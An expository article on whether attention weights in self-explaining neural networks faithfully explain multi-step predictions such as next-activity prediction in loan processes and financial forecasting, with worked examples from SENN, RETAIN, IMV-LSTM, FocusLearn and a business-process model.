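# Attention in self-explaining networks for multi-step tasks

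## Self-explaining networks, attention and multi-step tasks

A self-explaining network is a neural network that computes an explanation together with its prediction. A bank could use one to process loan applications. At each step, the network outputs a proposed next action, and the clerk sees which parts of the file counted towards it. Many such systems rely on attention, a component that computes a weight for each input and then adds up the weighted inputs. The inputs with the largest weights become the highlight, the set of items shown on the user's screen. Producing a highlight takes little extra computation, since the model computes the weights anyway, but establishing whether it correctly shows what the prediction depended on is much harder.

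Explanations can also be post-hoc, meaning that a separate method computes them after the model is trained. LIME, a popular post-hoc method, removes random words or features from an input, records how the model's output changes, fits a small linear model to those changes, and shows the user the linear model's coefficients. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2025) argues that post-hoc methods often require a lot of computation and have difficulty capturing how a model actually transforms its inputs. This is the usual argument for building explanations into the model. *Explainable Deep Learning* (Ras, Xie and colleagues, 2020) notes that training for the task and the explanation together is harder and probably takes more computing power. Both surveys count attention among the built-in methods.

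### The self-explaining network of 2018

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, gave the idea a precise form. They started from linear regression, which predicts with f(x) = θ₁x₁ + … + θₙxₙ + θ₀. People can read such a model because the inputs are things they can observe, every coefficient has a sign and a size, and the terms simply add up. The trouble is rigidity. Five years in the same job count for exactly as much in the application of a salaried nurse as in that of a self-employed builder. So Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola kept the sum but let a neural network compute the coefficients anew for every input:

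f(x) = θ(x)·h(x) = θ₁(x)h₁(x) + … + θₖ(x)hₖ(x)

Here h(x) is a short list of interpretable features, and θ(x) is the list of coefficients for this x. For example, an applicant might have an income feature of 0.8, a debt feature of 0.6 and a job-tenure feature of 0.5. If the network computes coefficients of 1.5, −2 and 0.4, the contributions are 1.2, −1.2 and 0.2, and the score is their sum, 0.2. The explanation is the list of features with their coefficients, and a user can check the addition by hand.

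The features may be the raw inputs, quantities that an expert defines, or concepts that the network learns. For learned concepts, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola train h as an autoencoder (a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it) and illustrate each concept with the training examples that activate it most. Their full definition allows the terms to be combined in ways other than a sum, provided that the terms stay separate and that raising one never lowers the score. It also requires k to be small, so that the explanation is short enough to read.

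None of this guarantees that the coefficients are meaningful. Suppose a network has a single input x, between 1 and 2, and training produces θ(x) = 1/x. Then f(x) = (1/x)·x = 1 for every x. The explanation gives x a coefficient between 0.5 and 1 and a contribution of 1, even though changing x has no effect on the output.

The remedy is a penalty during training. In a true linear model each coefficient equals the gradient, that is, the rate at which the output changes when the input changes a little. The penalty is the size of any gap between the two:

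L_θ = ‖∇ₓf(x) − θ(x)ᵀJₕ(x)‖

∇ₓf(x) is the gradient of the output, and Jₕ(x), the Jacobian, contains the rates at which the features change with the inputs. When the features are the raw inputs, Jₕ drops out and the penalty is the distance between the gradient and the coefficients. By the product rule, the gradient with respect to xⱼ is θⱼ(x) + Σᵢ xᵢ ∂θᵢ/∂xⱼ. The penalty therefore measures the sum over i, which is the influence xⱼ has by shifting the coefficients rather than through its own term. In the 1/x example, the gradient is 0 and the coefficient is 1/x, so the penalty is 1/x, well above zero. Training minimises the prediction error plus λ times the penalty, where the designer chooses λ. A larger λ makes the coefficients steadier near x but generally reduces accuracy somewhat.

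The penalty reduced accuracy only slightly where Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola measured its effect. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, accuracy fell from 99.11% without the penalty to 98.7% at the strongest setting they used. On COMPAS, a data set of criminal-risk scores, their network reached 82.02%, against 78.54% for ordinary logistic regression. Its explanations were also steadier than those of the post-hoc methods in their comparison. Faint noise on one digit changed a conventional network's predicted probability by at most 0.0001, yet the post-hoc explanations of that prediction changed considerably. All of these results are for single predictions on images or tables, with no sequence of steps. The penalty also governs only small changes near x, and deleting a document from a loan file is a larger change than that.

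### Attention as a weighted sum

Attention comes from machine translation, where it was meant to improve accuracy on long sentences. Earlier translation networks encoded the whole source sentence as one fixed-length vector, and their translations got worse as sentences got longer. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) introduced a network that keeps a vector for every source word and computes a new weighted sum of those vectors before each word of the translation.

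The computation begins with scores. A small network compares the current state of the output with each item i and returns a number eᵢ. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights:

αᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(eⱼ)

The weights are all positive and sum to one. The model multiplies each item's vector vᵢ by its weight αᵢ, adds up the results to get c = Σᵢ αᵢvᵢ, and uses c in its prediction. If the scores are 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Only the differences between scores matter, so scores of 12, 11 and 10 would give the same weights.

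In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) built the transformer almost entirely out of this operation. Language models such as GPT-3 use this architecture. Each item has a key vector, which is used to compute its score, and a value vector, which goes into the sum. The score is the dot product of the item's key with a query vector for the position being computed, divided by the square root of the number of entries in the key. Each attention layer runs eight of these computations, called heads, in parallel and then mixes their results. Vaswani and colleagues mention as a side benefit that self-attention, in which the positions of one sequence attend to each other, "could yield more interpretable models".

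### Weights that look like coefficients

Attention weights look like the coefficients θ(x) of a self-explaining network, because both multiply each item by a number that the network computes from the input. Ji and colleagues write both as a sum of αᵢ(x)xᵢ and distinguish them by the constraint on αᵢ. The coefficients of the 2018 network must approximate the gradient, while attention weights must be non-negative and sum to one. A mask is stricter and limits each αᵢ to 0 or 1. The softmax therefore constrains the values of the weights but not how they relate to the output.

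For example, suppose the scores of 2, 1 and 0 belong to a payslip, a bank statement and a record of a missed payment in a loan file. Suppose also that the last layer of the network converts each document's value into points for or against approval: 0 for the payslip, +1 for the bank statement and −4 for the missed payment. Multiplying these points by the attention weights gives contributions of 0, 0.24 and −0.36, which total −0.12, a refusal. Highlighting the document with the largest weight would show the clerk the payslip, which added nothing, although the missed payment decided the case with a weight of 0.09.

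The payslip still affected the outcome, by reducing the weights on the other documents. Removing it from the file makes the softmax divide its weight between the other two, which then have weights of about 0.73 and 0.27, and the total falls from about −0.1 to about −0.3.

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, derived the general relation for a text classifier with one attention layer and a linear layer on top. With a single head, the gradient of the output with respect to the vector for word t is

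αₜ · [ WᵥᵀWₗᵀ + (1/√d) · Wₗ(vₜ − Σₛ αₛvₛ) · Wₖᵀq ]

Wᵥ and Wₖ are the matrices that turn the word's vector into its value and its key, Wₗ is the final layer, q is the query and d is the length of the key. The product WᵥᵀWₗᵀ is the word's effect through its value, and the rest of the bracket is its effect through the attention weights, which shift when its key changes. Since the attention weight αₜ multiplies the whole bracket, a weight near zero keeps the gradient near zero unless the other quantities are very large. But a large weight does not establish the size or direction of the word's effect, because the bracket can be positive, negative or close to zero, and it depends on matrices that an attention display leaves out.

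The lack of a sign is visible in a film review that Lopardo and colleagues use as an example. Every method they compare marks "questionable" as highly significant, but only LIME and one of the gradient methods show that the word counted against the film. The attention weights rank "popular" highest, unlike all the other methods. With several heads, the designer also has to merge several sets of weights, and Lopardo and colleagues note that taking the average or the maximum can give very different explanations.

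Their formula holds for one layer. In deeper networks, attention mostly operates on internal states, which can contain information from anywhere in the input, so a large weight at one position does not necessarily mean that the word at that position was important. This was already true of the translation network of Bahdanau and colleagues, where each weighted vector held information about the whole sentence, with an emphasis on the words around its own position.

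### What a step is

Robotic process automation is software that carries out office procedures step by step, filling in forms, copying data between programs and sending messages as an employee would. For a loan, it might register the application, check the applicant's identity, request a payslip, check the credit history and decide. Simple robots follow a fixed script, but a learned model is useful when the right next step varies from case to case. The model can learn from an event log, which records the activity, performer and time of each step in a business process. Next-activity prediction is the task of predicting the next step of a running case from the steps so far. Each step is one activity in one case, and the model may have a dozen earlier events to weight by the time the software reaches the decision.

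Financial forecasting predicts several future values of a series, such as a share price or a company's monthly revenue, from its past values and often from related series. The forecast horizon is the set of future time points the model predicts, such as the next twelve months, and each point is a step. Some models compute the whole horizon in one pass. Others predict one month at a time and add each prediction to their input, so from the second month onwards a highlight may fall on the model's own earlier output rather than on observed data.

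In both tasks, attention can provide a table of weights with a row for each step and a column for each past event or date. Bahdanau and colleagues drew such tables for translation. In one, the model translates "the man" as "l' homme", and the row for "l'" has weight on both English words. This makes sense because the form of the French article depends on the noun.

With that table, a clerk can see that the software proposed a refusal because of another customer's credit record, and can stop the refusal before the letter goes out and before later steps use it as input. An analyst might accept a December forecast based on previous Decembers but distrust the same number if it is based on one bad week in spring. Ras and colleagues, who list loans and investments among the uses of deep networks, ask how a person accountable for a decision can justify relying on a network's recommendation. A highlight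 can help justify that reliance only if it is correct.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports what the model's prediction depended on. It is plausible if it looks convincing to people, and *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be plausible even if it is unfaithful or the model was wrong. The French example is evidence of plausibility, because Bahdanau and colleagues compared the weights with their own understanding of the two languages. That is a reasonable check on a translation, but it cannot establish what the network's output depended on.

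Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, think that confusing plausibility with faithfulness is dangerous. They describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst kind, because it has legal consequences and gives the judge no reason to doubt it.

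Showing that people make better decisions with explanations than without them doesn't establish that the explanations accurately reflect what the model relied on. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the highlighted words more convincing than the punctuation, so they trust the model more when it is right and make better decisions, even though every highlight misrepresents what the model relied on.

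An explanation built into the network still needs to be tested. Jacovi and Goldberg treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs the same evidence as any post-hoc method. They don't expect either kind of explanation to be perfectly faithful, because an explanation simplifies the computation it describes and will be wrong for some inputs. They prefer to measure how faithful a method is for a given model, task or type of input.

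Researchers disagree about whether a large attention weight means that the prediction depended on that item, and they have published experiments on both sides. In *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, Chaszczewicz (2023) calls the early habit of reading weights as importance "abstract and ill-defined". Part of the difficulty is that "depended" could mean that the prediction would change if the item were absent, if its content were slightly different, or if the model gave it another weight. The payslip in the loan file had the largest weight and a contribution of zero, yet removing it still changed the score. Anyone testing a highlight therefore has to decide first which kind of dependence the user cares about.

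## Where to place attention so that its weights refer to real inputs

The designer of the network has to decide what the attention weights multiply before anyone can test a highlight. In a loan case with five recorded events, the weights can apply to the events themselves or to five internal states that the network computes from them. The clerk sees one number beside each event in both designs, but the number applies to that event alone only in the first.

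### What a hidden state contains

Many sequence models are recurrent networks, which read one item at a time and use it to update a vector called the hidden state. Suppose the state is a single number, and at each event the network halves the old state and adds the new input, so that h₃ = x₃ + 0.5x₂ + 0.25x₁. If a missed payment enters as x₁ = 4 and the next two events enter as 0 and 0.2, then h₃ is 1.2, of which 1.0 came from the missed payment. If an attention layer puts most of its weight on h₃, the software highlights the third event, even though that event supplied only a sixth of the state.

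Networks that read the sequence in both directions mix even more, since every state then depends on every event. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, studied this in text classifiers with attention over a bidirectional LSTM, a common recurrent network that learns what to keep and what to forget. The last layer is linear and the weights sum to one, so the model's score is a weighted sum of the scores that each state would get on its own:

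score = Σₜ αₜ(W hₜ + b)

This let them calculate what the model would predict with all its attention on one word. On a set of news articles, a single word's state gave the model's answer an average probability of 0.887, where 0.5 would be undecided. When the states lead to such similar predictions, changing how the model divides its attention among them has little effect on its answer. Shuffling the attention weights at random lowered the F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms) from 95.9 to 92.0.

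In *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020) measured how similar the states were using conicity, the average cosine between each state and the mean of all the states. Conicity equals 1 when all the states point the same way. Across their 12 data sets it ranged from 0.43 to 0.77, far above the values for random vectors. On Yelp reviews, the model gave 28.6% of its attention to punctuation, which makes up 11.0% of the text. Mohankumar and colleagues suspect that the states hold summaries of the whole context. Even if the state at a full stop holds a useful summary, highlighting the full stop does not help a reader.

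Transformers have no recurrence, but from the second layer onwards their attention weights also multiply vectors that mix several inputs. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) measured this mixing in BERT, a twelve-layer language model. They computed the gradient of each internal vector with respect to every input word, then converted the sizes of those gradients into shares that sum to 100%. The median share of the word at the vector's own position was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, about 30% of the vectors had a larger share from some other word than from the word at their own position.

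They also found that the vectors remain recognisable. After a learned linear transformation, a search for the nearest word in the same sentence recovered the right word for 93% of the last layer's vectors. This is compatible with the earlier result because a vector can carry enough information to identify its word while responding mostly to other words. Labelling a vector with the word at its position is therefore usually defensible, but the label is a poor guide to what a large weight on that vector brings into the prediction. The shares measure sensitivity to small changes, though, so they are not an exact breakdown of the vector's content.

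### Tying the states to their inputs

A builder who needs a recurrent network can try to keep each state close to its own input. Tutek and Šnajder tried four ways of doing so. Two of them put the word's embedding (the vector that represents the word on entry) into the state, either by attaching it to the end or by adding it. Another adds a penalty to the training loss for the distance between the state hₜ and the embedding eₜ, averaged over the T words:

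L_tying = (δ/T) Σₜ ‖hₜ − eₜ‖²

The constant δ sets the strength of the penalty. The last method hides 15% of the words at random and trains the states to predict both the hidden words and the label. The table gives the F1 score with the trained weights, followed by how many points it fell when Tutek and Šnajder shuffled those weights.

| Data set | Ordinary model | Embedding attached | Distance penalty | Hidden-word training |
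|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews (SST) | 84.2 (−5.0) | 83.7 (−4.7) | 83.5 (−18.0) | 82.8 (−15.6) |
| News (AG) | 95.9 (−3.9) | 95.9 (−2.6) | 95.0 (−14.6) | 95.2 (−6.6) |
| Long film reviews (IMDB) | 88.3 (−13.4) | 88.3 (−14.0) | 87.1 (−43.3) | 87.5 (−26.5) |

The distance penalty lowers F1 by about one point and makes the predictions depend far more on where the attention goes. Attaching the embedding changes little on these three sets, probably because the network can still use the recurrent part of the state. On the news data, the estimated mutual information between states and embeddings (how much one reveals about the other) rose from 1.94 to 4.08 with the penalty. This supports the reading that each state is about its own word, which a large drop after shuffling doesn't prove by itself. Tutek and Šnajder still call the method "by no means" foolproof. In preliminary runs with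 three recurrent layers, shuffling the ordinary model's attention weights lowered the score on the news data by 0.1 points, so adding depth made the weights matter even less.

Mohankumar and colleagues instead trained the states to differ from one another by adding conicity to the loss. On the long film reviews, this cut conicity from 0.69 to 0.08, and accuracy fell from 89.49% to 88.54%. This makes the choice of weights matter, but a state can differ from the others without representing its own input. The state at the third event could contain only information about the first and still point in a different direction from the other states. If the weights are meant to highlight inputs, the distance penalty is closer to what the builder wants.

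### RETAIN and the contribution formula

*RETAIN* (Choi, Bahadori and colleagues, 2016) rearranged the network so that the weights multiply the inputs. The model predicts illness from a patient's record, which is a sequence of visits, each with a few codes for diagnoses, drugs and procedures. It keeps the recurrent networks but uses them only to compute the weights, which then multiply a linear embedding of each visit. Process researchers have reused this design for event logs, which have much the same form, with events in place of visits and attributes in place of codes.

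The computation has five steps:

1. The model embeds each visit as vⱼ = E xⱼ, where xⱼ records which codes are present and column k of the matrix E, written Eₖ, is the vector for code k.
2. A recurrent network reads the embeddings from the latest visit to the earliest and computes one score for each, which a softmax turns into weights αⱼ.
3. A second recurrent network, also reading backwards, computes a vector βⱼ for each visit. A tanh function keeps its entries between −1 and 1.
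4. The model forms the sum c = Σⱼ αⱼ βⱼ ⊙ vⱼ, where ⊙ means multiplying two vectors entry by entry.
5. The output score is Wc + b, which a final function converts to a probability.

To find what one code adds to the score, write the embedding as a sum over codes, vⱼ = Σₖ xⱼₖEₖ, and put it into the fourth and fifth steps. Once α and β are fixed, everything after the embedding is linear, so the sums move to the front:

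score = b + Σⱼ Σₖ αⱼ W(βⱼ ⊙ Eₖ) xⱼₖ

Each term belongs to one code in one visit, and that term is its contribution:

ω(j, k) = αⱼ W(βⱼ ⊙ Eₖ) xⱼₖ

Suppose a code has embedding (1, −0.5), output weights W = (2, 1), a visit weight of 0.3 and β = (0.8, −0.4). The entry-by-entry product of β and the embedding is (0.8, 0.2), W turns it into 1.8, and multiplying by 0.3 gives a contribution of ω = 0.54. With β = (−0.5, 0.2), the same code in the same visit would contribute −0.33, so a code can count for the prediction in one history and against it in another. The explanation should display ω rather than β. Although Choi and colleagues call β "variable-level" attention, its entries correspond to coordinates of the embedding, which have no names a user would recognise.

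Reading backwards matters when the model makes a prediction at every step. A network reading forwards would give the first event the same raw score each time, because it has processed no other events by then. A network reading backwards reaches the first event after all the later ones, so it can revise the weight on an old event as the case goes on. However, the model has to recompute its weights at each step, and training takes longer as the sequences grow.

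This structure was almost exactly as accurate as an ordinary recurrent network on Choi and colleagues' heart-failure task, which included 3,884 patients who developed the condition and 28,903 who did not. They report the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random patient who developed heart failure above a random one who did not. RETAIN reached 0.8705, the recurrent network 0.8706, and logistic regression on counts of codes 0.7900. All the records came from one health system, so a builder should repeat the comparison on their own process.

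An optional version of RETAIN also uses the dates of the visits, which raised the AUC by 0.003. The dates go into the two recurrent networks but not into the embedding, so they influence the weights but have no term in the sum. If a long delay can be a reason to decline a loan, and the clerk should see that reason, xⱼ must include the time since the last event.

### Weights without signs, contributions with them

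Suppose such a model has reached the decision in a loan case with three events. Let uⱼ = W(βⱼ ⊙ vⱼ) be the effect of event j, which is the amount event j would add to the score for "decline" if it had all the attention weight.

| Event | Weight | Effect on "decline" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application registered | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| Payslip received | 0.3 | −1.0 | −0.30 |
| Missed payment found | 0.1 | 4.0 | 0.40 |

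The contributions add up to 0.22, leaving out the constant b. As in the earlier loan file, the item with the smallest weight counts most. The payslip, with the second-largest weight, counts against declining.

*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) proposes measuring the length of each weighted vector rather than the weight alone. For these three numbers, that would give 0.12, 0.30 and 0.40, which is the right order, but the payslip would still look like a reason to decline. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) treats the sign as a separate requirement, so an explanation should show whether an input supports or suppresses the output. Methods without signs, such as raw attention, did worst on its test. In a model that answers questions about pictures, some of the image regions with the largest weights suppressed the answer.

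Allowing negative weights, for instance by replacing the softmax with tanh, doesn't solve the problem, because the sign of a weight means little by itself. In the RETAIN calculation above, a β entry of −0.4 was multiplied by an embedding entry of −0.5, and the product raised the score. A softmax weight works well as long as the effect it multiplies carries the sign and the screen shows their product.

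Different weights can also produce the same score. Weights of 0.35, 0.49 and 0.16 on the same three effects give 0.07 − 0.49 + 0.64, which is again 0.22, with the payslip now highest. Brunner and colleagues proved a general version of this for transformers. If a sequence has more items than a head's value vector has entries (64 in BERT), infinitely many sets of weights can produce the same output. A loan case with a dozen events is well below that limit, while a year of daily prices is above it. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) objects that the proof largely ignores the size of the key vectors, which also limits the weights a head can produce. It proposes transformers whose weights are easier to identify. Either way, the contributions describe the calculation the model carried out, and other calculations could have produced the same score.

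Next-activity prediction gives a further reason to show contributions, because the model computes a score for every possible activity but uses the same α for all of them. *Inherently Interpretable Time Series Classification via Multiple Instance Learning* (2023) notes that attention weights give only a general importance across all classes, and compares them with designs that score each time point for each class and then combine the scores. *SEA-Net* (2026) also scores before combining. A softmax over activities depends only on the differences between scores, so contributions also need to be compared across activities. If the missed payment adds 0.40 to "decline" and 0.60 to "ask for a guarantor", it makes declining less likely relative to asking for a guarantor.

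The score is an exact sum of the inputs' contributions only if nothing nonlinear comes between the weighted sum and the score. Models that classify tissue from microscope images often break this rule by passing the weighted sum of the image patches through a nonlinear classifier. *Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology* (2025) warns that patches with low attention can then still contribute substantially. The additive alternative in *Finding Regions of Interest in Whole Slide Images Using Multiple Instance Learning* (2024) passes each weighted patch through the classifier separately, so every patch has a signed score. A builder can include a nonlinear layer and still keep the contributions exact by putting it before the sum.

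### One attention layer or one for each feature

If a forecaster uses monthly sales, interest rates and advertising spending as inputs, a single attention layer over the months gives March one weight for all three series. RETAIN can still separate the series through ω because its embedding is linear, but a model with attention on ordinary recurrent states cannot, because each state blends all three.

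In *Exploring Interpretable LSTM Neural Networks over Multi-Variable Data*, Guo, Lin and Antulov-Fantulin (2019) gave each variable in their IMV-LSTM model its own hidden state and its own attention over time. A second attention layer then weights the variables. Each variable produces a forecast, and the expected value is the weighted average of these forecasts. If the forecasts are 100 from sales, 120 from interest rates and 90 from advertising, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the combined forecast is 50 + 36 + 18 = 104. An analyst can see that interest rates raised the combined forecast even though sales had more weight.

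IMV-LSTM comes in two versions. IMV-Tensor runs a separate LSTM for each variable, in parallel. IMV-Full computes the gates, which control how much each state keeps, from all the variables at once. Interest rates can therefore alter the state meant to represent sales, though only by rescaling it, as Guo and colleagues point out. IMV-Tensor is the safer choice for a highlight, and it needs about 1/N of the computation of a standard LSTM layer of the same size, where N is the number of variables. Even in IMV-Tensor, the weight on March refers to a state that includes January and February.

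*Benchmarking Attention-Based Interpretability of Deep Learning in Multivariate Time Series Predictions* (Barić, Fumić and colleagues, 2021) compared four attention models on artificial series with known causes. Only IMV-LSTM both predicted well and attributed its predictions correctly. This is some evidence for keeping variables separate, as IMV-LSTM does, though the models also differed in other ways. The Temporal Fusion Transformer, a widely used forecasting network, also weights variables separately from time steps.

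Su, Kloukinas and d'Avila Garcez (2023), in *FocusLearn*, used attention only to choose the features. During training, an LSTM reads all the series and an attention layer computes a weight for each feature. The features with the largest weights, ten in the main experiments, pass through a mask. Each of them then goes in its raw form to a small network of its own, whose initial weights the model multiplies by the feature's attention weight. The outputs add up:

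f(x) = β + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here β is a constant. After training, the LSTM and the attention layer are discarded, and only the small networks run. Each fᵢ depends on one number, so a user can plot it as a curve. In a forecast of air pollution, the curve for sulphur dioxide fell once the concentration passed 320 micrograms per cubic metre. Su and colleagues had little data above 100, and the plot makes it easy to see that this part of the model needs checking.

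On that task, FocusLearn had a symmetric percentage error of 0.264 (lower is better), compared with 0.294 for an LSTM and 0.522 for an additive model without the attention. Some of the other comparisons are weaker than they look. FocusLearn classified brain recordings with 82% accuracy and the LSTM with 50%, but 50% on a two-way choice suggests that the LSTM learned nothing. On a rain forecast, using ten features gave 85% accuracy, more than double the accuracy with all 21. The larger model must therefore have scored below 43% on a yes-or-no question, which looks more like failed training than harm from the eleven extra features.

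FocusLearn simply adds up the contributions of its features, with no interactions between them, so a missed payment adds the same amount for an applicant with a high income as for one with none. The mask is also the same for every case, so a feature that matters only in rare cases may never pass it. FocusLearn therefore has some of the rigidity of linear regression, although it fits curves instead of straight lines.

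### The weights still depend on the whole input

RETAIN avoids that rigidity by computing its weights, α and β, from the entire record. If α and β are held fixed, the contributions add up exactly, but changing any input can change both, so the contributions don't fully explain that input's effect on the output.

The loan example shows how much this can matter. The registration contributed 0.12 towards declining, so a clerk might expect the score to fall from 0.22 to 0.10 without it. Suppose that the effects and raw attention scores of the other two events stay as they were. Their weights rise to 0.75 and 0.25, and the new score is −0.75 + 1.00 = 0.25. Removing an event with a positive contribution has raised the score. In general, if S is the sum of the contributions, removing event j changes it by

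αⱼ(S − uⱼ) / (1 − αⱼ)

The direction depends on whether the event's effect is above or below the weighted average S, and the registration's effect of 0.2 is just below S, which is 0.22. For the payslip, the contribution suggests a rise of 0.30, but the actual rise is 0.52. For the missed payment, the contribution suggests a fall of 0.40, which is close to the actual fall of 0.42.

In RETAIN itself, the other scores would change because the recurrent networks would read a different sequence. Choi and colleagues report that the model put one patient's risk of heart failure at 24.7%. When they reversed the order of the visits, the risk fell to 9.0%, although every code and embedding was the same. The whole difference came through the weights, and no term in the sum represents order. When they added two heart drugs to the original record, the drugs made negative contributions. The positive contributions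 of heart valve disease and irregular heartbeat in the last visit also shrank, so some of the drugs' influence was attributed to the diseases.

Guo and colleagues argue that RETAIN's contribution coefficients are biased because attention computed from mixed states cannot measure the importance of single variables. This objection holds for the weights, although RETAIN multiplies them by values that are still unmixed. It does not apply to FocusLearn, which runs no attention at prediction time. A builder who needs the weights to respond to context can have the software rerun the model without each event in turn and show the change in score beside that event's contribution. A case with a dozen events needs twelve extra runs.

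## Highlighting the events behind each step of a business process

*Building Interpretable Models for Business Process Prediction* (Wickramanayake, He and colleagues, 2021) adapts RETAIN to predict the next activity in a loan process. Its main data set is a public log of 13,087 loan applications to a Dutch bank. One of those applications began as follows.

| Event | Activity | Performer | Time since first event |
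|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Submitted | 112 | 0 seconds |
| 2 | Partly submitted | 112 | 0.3 seconds |
| 3 | Pre-accepted | 112 | 53 seconds |
| 4 | Accepted | 10862 | 11 hours 4 minutes |

The model learns from prefixes, the first few events of a case. With the first three rows as input, the correct answer is "accepted". With all four, it is the selection of an offer, the next entry in the log. A case therefore supplies a training example after almost every event, and the model produces a new prediction and highlight for a running case whenever an event arrives.

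### From a prefix to a highlight

The model uses two kinds of weight. Event attention, α, is a softmax over the events in the prefix. Attribute attention, β, uses a tanh function to weight each attribute of each event. Bidirectional LSTMs compute both from the prefix, and the weights then multiply the inputs, as in RETAIN. The inputs are the activity, performer and elapsed time of each event, so the model can highlight a long delay. A final layer turns the weighted sum into a probability for each possible next activity.

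Wickramanayake and colleagues built two versions of their model. The shared version turns each event's activity and performer into embeddings and joins them with the elapsed time in one vector. One LSTM reads these vectors to compute α and another reads them to compute β, so the weight on a performer can also depend on the activities and times.

The specialised version combines the attributes later than the shared version does. It represents an activity as a row of zeros with a single 1 in that activity's position, and does the same for performers. Three LSTMs compute β separately for activities, performers and times, and a fourth reads the weighted attributes together to compute α. Each entry of β therefore applies to one named activity or performer, whereas β in the shared version applies to embeddings, as in RETAIN.

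The two versions also choose their highlights differently. In the shared version, the software finds the events with the largest α and then compares the products of α and β for those events' attributes. In the specialised version, it takes the largest product for each of activity, performer and time, so the three may come from different events. Suppose the third event above has α = 0.7, with β = 0.8 for its performer and 0.3 for its activity. The products are 0.56 and 0.21, so the clerk sees "performed by 112" as the stronger reason.

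### Accuracy on the loan log

Wickramanayake and colleagues kept only completed events, which left 164,506 events, 23 activities and an average of 12.6 events per case. On this whole log, the shared version predicted the next activity with an accuracy of 0.79 and the specialised version with 0.78. They also trained both versions on three parts of the log. The table compares the accuracy of both versions, in per cent, with the range for the earlier models the researchers list.

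| Part of the log | Shared | Specialised | Earlier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete log | 78.6 | 77.7 | 63.4 to 79.8 |
| Application status | 74.9 | 74.9 | 65.1 to 79.3 |
| Offers | 82.1 | 81.6 | 73.6 to 85.5 |
| Staff work items | 84.4 | 83.8 | 65.0 to 77.0 |

Both versions come within about two points of the best earlier model on the complete log and within about four or five on the application and offer logs. Separating the attributes lowers performance by less than one point on every log.

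The seven-point lead on the staff work items is less certain. Wickramanayake and colleagues suggest that it comes from elapsed time, which the earlier models did not use. But they copied the earlier models' figures from a published benchmark instead of retraining the models, so differences in data preparation could explain part of the lead. They also did not train their own network without attention, which would have shown how much the highlights reduce accuracy.

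### The role_112 case

To judge the highlights, Wickramanayake and colleagues looked at points where the process can branch. The first is pre-acceptance, the third event in the table above. Both versions predict one of two activities after it, "filling in information for the application" or "fixing incoming lead".

When the prediction is "filling in information", both versions highlight that role_112 performed the last activity. This holds across the test cases as a whole and in single cases, whether the prediction is right or wrong. The predictions are weak. Wickramanayake and colleagues report a highest probability of 0.55, although one of their examples shows 0.56. In that example, the bank accepted the application instead, as it did in the case above.

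The log explains the highlight because the performer distinguishes the cases better than the activities do. Up to pre-acceptance, nearly all cases contain the same activities in the same order, so the activities do little to help the model predict what comes next. Role_112, however, handled every case that did not continue to "fixing incoming lead". Wickramanayake and colleagues think role_112 is probably an automated agent, which fits the 53 seconds it took to move an application from submission to pre-acceptance. Among the cases role_112 handled, "filling in information" is the most common next activity, and the model predicts it.

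The highlight exposed a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the answer in the data but isn't a reason a loan officer would accept. Nothing about the applicant supports the prediction. If the bank moved its automated steps to a new account number, the pattern would disappear even though the process was the same. A clerk who saw only "filling in information" couldn't know this. The highlight alone wouldn't be enough either, because working out what role_112 was also required the low probability and a look at the log.

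Predictions of "fixing incoming lead" are harder to interpret. In the tests they had no false alarms or missed cases, and both versions highlight elapsed time. Wickramanayake and colleagues reason that many employees handle these cases, so the model cannot rely on any one performer. However, it could rely on the absence of role_112. If role_112 raises the score for "filling in information", a case without it has a lower score for that activity, which makes "fixing incoming lead" more likely. An absent performer's input and contribution are both 0, so no list of contributions would include it. Changing the performer to role_112 in these cases and rerunning the model would show whether the prediction depends on time alone.

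### Whether the highlight is "true to the model"

Later in the process, the bank telephones customers who have received an offer. When the model predicts that the customer will return the offer, the shared version highlights the last three calls. The specialised version concentrates on the last time the bank sent an offer, along with the calls and the elapsed time. Wickramanayake and colleagues prefer the second highlight because it fits the actual process better. They checked the highlights against expert reports on the log and against maps of the process.

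Those checks measure plausibility. The two versions are separate networks, and one may depend on the calls while the other depends on the offer. Wickramanayake and colleagues argue for faithfulness on the grounds that an explanation taken from the inside of a model "will be true to the model", but they assume this without testing it. Jacovi and Goldberg ask for the same evidence for such claims as for any post-hoc method.

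The highlight may not mark the input that contributes most to the prediction, because it uses the product of α and β and leaves out the final layer's weights, which RETAIN's contribution formula includes. In the earlier example, this product was 0.56 for the performer and 0.21 for the activity. Suppose the final layer of the specialised version is linear before its softmax. If the final weights for "filling in information" are 0.5 for the performer and 2 for the activity, the contributions are 0.28 and 0.42, so the activity contributes more even though the highlight ranks the performer first. If the performer's weight for "accepted" is 0.9, the performer adds 0.50 to that score, so role_112 favours "accepted" over "filling in information". The highlight cannot show this difference, because the product of α and β is the same for every possible next activity. The software can multiply by the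 final weights before choosing the highlight, without retraining.

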